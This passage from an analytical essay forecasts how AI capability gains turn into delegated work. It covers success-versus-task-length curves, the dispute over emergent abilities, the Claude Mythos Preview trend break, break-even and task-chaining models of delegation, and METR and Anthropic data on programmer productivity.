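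The curve was nearly flat. Models succeeded on 60% of the examples overall, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found a drop of 1.08 in METR's data, four times as large. Progress was also broad. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models went from about 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that continued, they would succeed 88–97% of the time on most of the tasks by 2030.

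Success on a task of fixed length rose by 0.411 log-odds a year. Going from 10% to 90% success requires a rise of 4.39 log-odds, which would take about 10.7 years at that rate. Yet in the same estimates, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data. Because the curve of success against task length is nearly flat, a small rise in success corresponds to a very large increase in length. A doubling time is therefore a poor guide to the speed of a changeover unless one also knows the curve's slope, which is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

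The researchers tested several explanations for the difference from METR's results. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changed its slope. Workers' errors in estimating task length could make a steep curve look this flat only if their estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain all of the difference either, since the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, close to the average. The researchers think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks have definite right answers, while much office work is open-ended.

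The format probably matters too. Each example contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or consulting anybody. A week-long job often involves many steps that depend on earlier ones, and a 700-word answer has little room for them. Workers can judge whether such an answer reads like acceptable work, but not as easily whether a week's work has been done. The study is good evidence that AI's written answers have improved gradually across many occupations, but weaker evidence about research projects in which an agent has to run an experiment, interpret the result and build on it.

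### A single job can change faster than the average

The average success rate can rise slowly even if success at each individual job rises quickly. Imagine a thousand jobs, each of which goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding within a year, with the changeovers spread over a decade. The average takes ten years to rise, but each worker sees the change within one year. Mertens and colleagues had different models attempt each example, but no model attempted the same example more than once, so their results can't rule out this pattern.

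METR runs each agent six times on each task. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A 50% success rate therefore usually means that an agent can do about half the jobs, rather than that it has an even chance at each.

This makes the changeover for a single job faster than the table suggests. Zhao also cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for one success was about 2.3 times as long as the horizon for four in a row. It would be four times as long if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the hazard were constant. In Zhao's model, the ratio is 4^(1/*k*), where *k* now describes a single task, so *k* is about 1.6.

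If progress made every task easier by the same factor, the success rate on a particular job would rise from 10% to 90% in about 2.8 doublings. That would take 11 months if each doubling took four months, and 19 months if each took seven. These figures are rough because real progress is less uniform. Still, forecasts should allow about a year for the changeover in one well-defined job and several years for a whole category of work.

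### Retries, corrections and shared errors

A laboratory can also run an agent several times and keep the best result. If the attempts are independent and somebody can recognise a correct one, *m* attempts succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

If each of three independent attempts has an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. On the constant-hazard curve, this combined chance rises from 10% to 90% in only 2.4 doublings of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, three attempts reach 90% about ten months earlier than a single attempt would. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends partly on how much work it takes to check them.

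Attempts by the same model are far from independent, however. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If its chance of success on each of those was one half, three attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 62.5%. More attempts could never raise the rate past 67%, because GPT-5 always failed on another third of the tasks. Sinha and colleagues also tried running a model several times and taking the most common answer, but this let it complete only slightly longer tasks.

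The same agreement between runs makes a system more predictable. With those proportions, an agent that had succeeded once on a job would succeed on a repeat about 83% of the time. A laboratory could therefore test which recurring jobs it can safely hand over, well before the agent is reliable on average. Such tests are less useful for research, where projects rarely repeat.

Self-correction can do more than retries, because it stops an error before it spoils later steps. If an agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the length of job it has an even chance of finishing grows from 69 steps to 693. That increase equals 3.3 doublings of the horizon, or 13 months of progress at four months per doubling. If one new model brought this ability all at once, most of a changeover could happen in a single release. This is the strongest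 argument for expecting a more abrupt change than the curves show.

How much an agent gains depends on how many of its own mistakes it detects. If it misses half of them, accuracy per step rises only to 99.5%, and the chance of finishing falls to 50% at 138 steps. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, telling models to check their answers did not fully stop earlier errors from causing new ones. A second copy of the same model may miss the same errors, so an independent test, such as running the code or repeating the measurement, is likely to catch more.

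## Checking that a jump is not produced by the measure

When a score leaps from one AI model to the next, the models may have changed suddenly, or steady progress may only look sudden on that test. A forecaster can run five checks to tell which:

1. Rescore the same answers with partial credit, counting correct steps instead of perfect answers.
2. Redraw the graph on another scale and see whether the jump remains.
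3. Add test items, including harder ones, so that rare successes show up and the best models don't all score near 100%.
4. Include unreleased models and intermediate versions, because a company that skips a release makes two small steps look like one large one.
5. Fit the trend with and without a break, and compare how well each fit predicts results it did not use.

Several of these checks come out of a dispute about language models that began in 2022.

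### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from small models would fail to predict it. The paper plots published scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On three-digit addition and subtraction, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored far higher.

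Even experts can misjudge why results stay flat. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could partly explain the jumps. On six tests, they measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer, and it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which have no intermediate steps to reward. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

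In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way answers were scored could account for most of the reported jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, but the share of entirely correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

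"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of measure can produce a jump, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only perfect answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly on the longer answers. When the same outputs were rescored by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. A further test counted only perfect answers but used more questions, and even the smallest model did better than chance. A short test can easily miss such a low success rate. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 50 questions, but less than one chance in 20,000 of scoring zero on 1,000.

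Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of a jump, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand. The team also created jumps deliberately. They trained image-processing networks whose errors shrank smoothly as the networks grew, then counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff. Measured this way, the larger networks seemed to have suddenly learned to reconstruct images. Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that language models can have emergent abilities, but they argue that some of the reported ones weren't real.

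### Jumps that survive rescoring

Later experiments found changes that partial credit does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared them by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts that text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and maths word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed gradually, but extrapolating from the earlier flat scores would not have predicted the rise.

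On the two exams, the bend remained when the researchers measured the probability that models gave to the right answer. A third measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. But Du and colleagues note that a better Brier score doesn't always mean greater skill. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% probability to a random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25%, its score falls to 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Partial credit can therefore make progress look smooth, just as all-or-nothing scoring can make it look sudden.

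Chance also affects whether a model learns a task. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting point fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The clusters remained under a continuous measure. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), larger models are more likely to land in the successful cluster. If a developer trains only one model of each size, a gradual rise in the odds of success will look like a jump at the first size where the model happens to learn the task.

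The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems the fairest view of the dispute. For a forecaster, whether anyone can predict a jump matters more than whether the metric produced it.

One approach is to measure very low success rates precisely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, whose resolution is fine enough to predict a larger model's chance of solving a problem from small models' results.

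Another check is to look inside the model for an early sign of the ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points. In each, a component that looks back at the previous word formed before the model learned to continue repeated patterns. When the component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with about 15% of training still to go before the ability appeared. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, it also formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from acquiring the ability. A stricter rule, which required more of the mechanism to be present, gave no false alarms. The method works only for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, and Howe has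 shown it only in small models. Researchers can't yet use it to tell that a model is about to become good at choosing research questions.

### When all-or-nothing scoring is the right choice

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on one metric but rises smoothly on a finer one. For an employer, the answer depends on how much nearly correct work is worth.

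Imagine that an exporter uses AI to fill in customs forms with 30 fields, and the customs office rejects any form with an error. If the AI's error rate per field halves each year and errors are independent, the results are:

| Year | Fields correct | Forms without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 96% | 29% |
| 3 | 98% | 55% |
| 4 | 99% | 74% |

In three years the AI has gone from nearly useless to fairly dependable at completing whole forms correctly, even though its progress measured by individual fields is slowing. The forecaster needs both columns, because the error rate per field follows a regular trend that can be extrapolated, while the share of perfect forms determines whether the exporter can stop checking them.

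If a clerk reviews every form anyway, partial credit better reflects what the exporter gains, since each correct field saves the clerk some typing. A smooth trend in partial credit can therefore accompany a gradual change in how much AI assists people and a much sharper change in how much they delegate to it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best metric depends on what people want, and knew of no study testing whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

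Some forms of partial credit are worth nothing to anybody. An invoice for £9,237 instead of £4,237 has only one wrong digit.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it shared with selected partners to help them secure their software. The model scored well above the trend on Anthropic's capability index, which uses Epoch AI's method but draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores can't be compared with Epoch's.

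To measure the change, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. In its simplest form, such a fit is

$$y(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - t_0)$$

where *y* is the score and *t*₀ the date of the break. The slope is *b* before the break and *b* + *c* after it, so progress has accelerated by a factor of (*b* + *c*)/*b*. Anthropic tried three break dates, each the release of an earlier model, and got factors from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

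Most of this spread comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose the newest model lies Δ points above the old line, and the new line leaves the old one a time τ earlier and runs straight to that model. The acceleration is then

$$1 + \frac{\Delta}{b\,\tau}$$

If the old trend is 15 points a year and the new model is 6 points above it, the estimated acceleration is a factor of 3.4 if the trend broke two months before the model, about 2 if it broke five months before, and 1.4 if it broke a year before. The model's lead over the old trend, Δ/*b*, is about five months in every case, so it is a better figure to report than the acceleration. In a later fit, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year, which is also a lead of about five months.

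Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also rebuilt the index as it would have stood at each past release, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It remained most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. Few were hard enough for Mythos Preview, and another reasonable selection could have made the model's lead larger or smaller.

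The choice of comparison models matters too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but was roughly on trend in outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index. Todd guessed that the two indexes contained different kinds of tests. A reader replied that the outside estimates were Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch's scale to allow comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. If so, Anthropic may have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, which would not be an acceleration of the whole field.

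Tests of hacking skill give more reason to think that the model was unusual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen such benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some observers had seen no advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because many early tests were too easy to separate the two models and because some people had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Harder tests revealed the gap. The earlier version's results also show that part of the jump happened inside the company, where outsiders would normally not have seen it.

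Epoch AI was more cautious about Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. A jump in results is evidence of a jump in capability only if spending stayed about the same. At curl, a heavily checked software project that had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

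A bend in the trend also doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI, but it kept the details confidential. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was close to the old trend. This fits a one-off gain from a larger model better than a general speedup in the company's research.

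### What holds on any scale

Lewis's argument that no measure of AI capability has equal steps applies to all these fits. Suppose *C* is a model's score on some index, and *y* = *g*(*C*) is another scale that ranks all models in the same order. Then

$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} = g''(C)\left(\frac{dC}{dt}\right)^2 + g'(C)\,\frac{d^2C}{dt^2}$$

If *C* rises in a straight line, the last term is zero, but *y* still accelerates wherever *g* curves upwards. For example, the time horizon accelerates when the index rises steadily. A gradual acceleration therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

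A sharp corner in the trend is more robust to the choice of measure. The slope of *y* is *g*′(*C*) times the slope of *C*, and if *g* is smooth, *g*′(*C*) is the same just before and just after the corner. So if progress on *C* suddenly doubles in speed, progress on *y* does too. But seeing such a corner clearly requires several models soon before and soon after it, and Mythos Preview was a single model.

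The scale itself can also create a bend, especially if it combines easier and harder tests. This may explain part of the acceleration in 2024. METR's task set combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, while Epoch's index gained many reasoning tests around the time reasoning models appeared. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress will seem to speed up once models reach them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics. This is better than judging a bend by eye, but it can't rule out a flaw that several of the metrics share.

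Rankings and dates stay the same under any change of scale, and so does a lead measured in the months before another developer's model matches the score. It also makes sense to say that a quantity has doubled if it has natural units, such as the share of a fixed set of jobs that AI finishes, the hours people spend correcting its work or the cost of each accepted result. A laboratory can test and use the claim that "AI now finishes 60% of these analyses, up from 30% in January", whereas "AI is progressing three times as fast" is hard to check.

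## Finding the point where handing work to AI pays

Whether an AI system that succeeds 60% of the time is worth using for a job depends on how long a person has to spend on each attempt, compared with how long the job takes by hand.

Let *M* be the time the job takes by hand, *c* the time a person spends instructing the AI and checking one result, and *p* the chance that the result is good. Suppose the person lets the AI try once and does the job by hand if the result is bad. The expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*M*, which is less than *M* when

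$$p > \frac{c}{M}$$

The ratio *c*/*M* is the break-even success rate. If a job takes 60 minutes by hand (*M*) and 20 minutes to instruct the AI and check its work (*c*), delegating it saves time on average once the AI succeeds more than a third of the time.

The same rule applies if the person keeps asking until a result is good. That takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected time is *c*/*p*, which is less than *M* under the same condition. But this calculation assumes that attempts are independent. An AI that fails at a job tends to fail at it again, so it is usually sensible to give up after a try or two.

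The break-even rate is low for jobs that are slow to do and quick to check. Finding the cause of a crash might take a programmer five hours, while confirming a proposed fix takes 15 minutes, so a success rate just above 5% is enough to justify delegating. The rate is high where checking means repeating most of the work. If a scientist can choose a research question in two hours but needs an hour and three-quarters to judge an AI's choice, delegating is worthwhile only if the AI succeeds more than 88% of the time.

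Handing a job to AI can become worthwhile without any improvement in the model. If a new tool tests results automatically and cuts *c* from 20 minutes to 10, the break-even rate for the one-hour job falls from 33% to 17%. The rate also differs between people. It is 67% for an expert who does the same job in half an hour and spends 20 minutes instructing and checking.

Setting up an AI system takes time too, and some errors slip through the check. Let *F* be the set-up time, *n* the number of times the job recurs, *u* the chance that a bad result passes the check, and *L* the damage it does before somebody finds it and redoes the job. Delegation then pays when

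$$p > \frac{c + F/n + uL}{M}$$

Suppose that setting up AI for the one-hour job takes five hours, the job recurs 30 times, and one result in 50 contains an unnoticed error that wastes ten hours. The break-even rate rises from 33% to 70%. If the job recurs 300 times instead, the rate is 55%. Research projects rarely repeat, which makes them harder to delegate than routine work of the same difficulty.

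Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, extend this comparison to include the risks of breaking regulations and losing reputation. In their basic model, the cheapest choice is to give a whole task to either the person or the AI, so a small change in costs can move the whole task from one to the other. This result depends on the cost per unit of work staying the same however much the firm hands over. A firm can still use both if it must keep a minimum share of human work or if costs differ between tasks.

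Workers who can rearrange their own time may switch to AI less completely. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker who divides the day between doing tasks and supervising AI. To be worth using, the AI must produce more per hour of supervision than the worker produces per hour of doing the same tasks, which is a form of the break-even rule (*p*/*c* > 1/*M*). It must also produce something the job needs more of. An analyst who already has plenty of charts gains little from a system that produces charts ten times faster. Just above the threshold for using AI at all, a small gain in capability greatly widens the range of tools worth using. But workers keep doing some of the work themselves until capability reaches a higher threshold, so their reliance on AI can grow gradually even if they start using it suddenly.

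### One check for several steps

Most jobs have several steps, and a person who checks the AI's output after each one may save little time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the person checks only the last output of a run of AI steps, which the paper calls a chain. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, has AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, reads the draft but not the intermediate results, and then presents the findings.

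If the steps in a chain succeed with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, and one attempt takes *t* minutes to instruct and check, the expected time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

because every step has to succeed and the AI repeats the whole chain until they all do. A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often.

Chaining can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that people do much better. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps, measured in arbitrary units of time:

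| Step | By hand | To instruct and check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm considers each step separately, it does steps 1 and 2 by hand and gives step 3 to AI, for a total of 35.4 units. A single chain takes 15.6 units, even though AI fails at step 2 seven times in ten. Most of the saving comes from step 1. AI does this step reliably, but checking it takes a person as long as doing it, and inside the chain nobody needs to check it.

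Research can have a similar structure. AI runs an experiment, a person interprets the result and chooses the next experiment, and AI runs that one. Even if the person has better judgement, it may be cheaper to let AI continue on its own, as long as someone can tell from the final result whether it made a bad choice along the way. That is often hard to tell in research. In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own failed runs for a finding, and a reader who saw only a polished final report might well have missed the mistake.

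The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do both in one chain, and the total falls to about 24. The share of steps that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how much of a job a firm will give it.

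### Where the best arrangement changes

Suppose a job has three steps, each of which takes 60 minutes by hand or 20 minutes to instruct and check. AI succeeds at each step with the same probability *p*, and it repeats failed runs in full. The best arrangement then depends on *p* as follows:

| Arrangement | Expected minutes | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps by hand | 180 | below 0.33 |
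| Three AI steps, each checked | 60/*p* | 0.33 to 0.50 |
| A chain of two, plus one checked step | 20/*p*² + 20/*p* | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| One chain of three | 20/*p*³ | above 0.62 |

Each threshold is the value of *p* at which two neighbouring rows take the same time. Setting 180 equal to 60/*p* gives one third, and setting 60/*p* equal to 20/*p*² + 20/*p* gives one half. The last threshold is the positive solution of *p*² + *p* = 1, which is about 0.618.

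The expected time falls continuously, from 180 minutes at the first threshold to 120 at the second and 85 at the third. The way the work is organized changes more abruptly. When the success rate rises from 61% to 63%, the job takes 80 minutes instead of 87, but the person stops seeing intermediate results. A forecaster who looks only at output per person could miss this change.

The benefit of further improvement in AI also jumps at certain success rates. Each extra percentage point saves 2.4 minutes just below a success rate of 50% and 4.0 minutes just above it. At 62%, the saving per point rises from 2.2 minutes to 4.1. Below 33%, improvement saves no time because nobody is using the AI.

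Demirer and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For any fixed arrangement that uses AI, the expected time falls smoothly as AI improves, and each further improvement saves less than the last. The firm picks the cheapest arrangement, so its cost follows the lowest of several smooth curves. When a new curve becomes the lowest, it must be falling at least as fast as the old one to cross below it. The return to better AI therefore never drops at a threshold, and it jumps unless the two curves have the same slope where they meet. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the return rises almost thirtyfold when a difficult step joins the chain.

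How long a firm takes to move from hand work to a single chain depends on how fast the success rate rises. On the constant-hazard curve, raising the success rate from 33% to 62% requires a time horizon 2.3 times as long, which takes about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. At the rate at which Mertens and colleagues saw AI improve at office work, the same rise would take nearly three years.

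Both figures assume that a chain of three steps takes no longer to check than a single step. If each additional step adds ten minutes of checking, a chain of two becomes worthwhile only at a success rate of 75%, and a chain of three at 85%. The move from hand work to a single chain then takes about 11 months instead of five at the faster rate. If each additional step adds the full 20 minutes, chaining is never worthwhile. Zhao found that steps get harder in longer jobs, which would also raise the thresholds. But a person who can find the faulty step and restart from there should start chaining earlier.

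### Evidence from occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two collections of tasks. O\*NET lists about 18,000 tasks by occupation, but not in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model put them in order. The other, the Process Classification Framework, catalogues business processes such as procurement and order management. It covers a narrower range of work, but practitioners recorded the order of its 13,482 steps. To identify the steps that AI was already doing, they used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do.

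AI's steps came in runs that averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the data at random. Long runs were still rare, since an average of 1.45 means that more than half of the runs were a single step.

Demirer and colleagues also compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it did the step next to it. Overall, AI did 13% of the tasks. Whether AI did a step two places away made no clear difference in these comparisons.

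The model also predicts that firms will use less AI where the steps AI can do are scattered through the job. This was true of the business processes, but there was no clear effect in the occupations, perhaps because the language model's ordering of the steps was too inaccurate.

Demirer and colleagues stress that these associations do not establish cause. Neighbouring steps tend to be alike, so AI may do both simply because it is good at that kind of work. Comparing similar tasks across occupations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The usage data also don't show whether the same person handed over neighbouring steps together. And because the data are a snapshot, they can't show firms reorganising as AI passes a threshold, so for now that prediction rests on the mathematics.

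### Trials with experienced programmers

Programming shows the change over time because researchers have measured the same kind of work with successive generations of AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

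The developers took 19% longer to finish the tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The break-even rule helps explain the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to its code. At that rate, using AI slows developers down if instructing and checking it takes more than 44% as long as writing the code by hand. The trial didn't measure this ratio, but it was probably high. The developers knew their projects so well that they could work quickly by hand, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew better. The AI's code was also hard to check, because the projects averaged over a million lines and had strict standards. Becker and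 colleagues caution that AI might still have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

People who can't tell that AI is slowing them down may adopt it before it saves them time. Some developers also found that working with AI took less effort, which may be reason enough to use it. Widespread use is therefore weak evidence that the success rate has passed break-even.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

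The true saving was probably larger, because the trial had come to exclude the work where AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

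Self-reports suggest larger gains. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and 3 times as fast. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. On one of the value questions, they put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

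There are reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain on at least two measures. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### How much was the models

The change in who writes the code was much larger than any of these gains. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude wrote over 80%. Code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026.

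These two figures suggest that much of Claude's code adds to what engineers used to produce rather than replacing it. If output is eight times the old level and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's entire previous output. Some of that remainder is code that other programs generated or that Anthropic failed to attribute to Claude, so engineers are probably not writing more by hand than before.

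Kwa, a METR researcher, has estimated what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. If coding took up a share *s* of working time before AI, and code output has risen by a factor *K*, a standard economic model gives an uplift of

$$U = K^{s}$$

If *s* is one half and *K* is 8, the uplift is 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up important code less than routine code. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines for the same task, as METR's first trial tentatively suggests, the uplift falls to around 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

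The survey and trial results match more closely on how fast the benefit grew than on how large it was. In METR's trials, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82 for the returning developers, an improvement by a factor of about 1.5. The survey answers rose by about the same factor between March 2025 and March 2026. The trial estimates are very uncertain and the two groups differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, near a break-even point, where doing the work by hand and delegating it take about the same time, one would expect a moderate gain in speed to accompany a huge change in who writes the code.

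Better models explain part of the change. Anthropic's engineers had used Claude Code for most of 2025, but their output was only 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter, when, as Kwa notes, they had Claude Mythos Preview. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A job with a break-even success rate between 26% and 76% becomes worth handing over during such a rise. These success rates measure skill imperfectly, though, because another copy of Claude judged the results and the mix of tasks changed.

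Better tools also mattered. Anthropic's code output began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions. An agent that runs its own tests can fix many errors before a person sees them, which raises *p* and lowers *c* even if the underlying model stays the same. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 developers. The number of code changes that developers saved rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The biggest step came with interactive agents, although newer tools usually also contain newer models. The gains were much smaller for released software. In the four app marketplaces studied, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not increase.

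People's habits can make a large difference to how much time the same agent saves. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. The person with the largest saving ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel lets a person instruct one while another works. With only seven people, METR couldn't tell whether running more agents caused the larger savings.

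METR regards these figures as upper limits on the real gain. The language model usually gave longer estimates than the staff did, and people use agents mainly where they expect them to help. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours of coding, then spends four hours in meetings, gets only 2.5 times as much done that day. Some of the work would also not have been done without AI. Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so counting that time as saved exaggerates the benefit. For such jobs, *M* in the break-even rule should be the most time anyone would have thought worth spending on the result.

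An experiment could separate the effect of models from that of tools by having programmers do similar jobs with an early-2025 model in a 2026 agent and with a 2026 model in an early-2025 editor. Neither METR's trials nor Anthropic's figures include this comparison. The timing suggests that new tools started the shift in 2025 and that better models contributed more in early 2026. The change took about 15 months at Anthropic, which had early access to its own models and strong reasons to use them.

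## Working out what the remaining human steps hold back

Anthropic got eight times as much code but not eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. Researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to finish and decide what the results mean. Economists call a step a weak link if it limits total output however much the other steps improve. Weak links explain why automating most of a job can change little until the rest is automated, when the change can be large.

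### The speedup formula

Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the working time on a project and does it *s* times faster, while people do the rest at their old pace. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, so the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much a program gains from extra processors.

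| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Instant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

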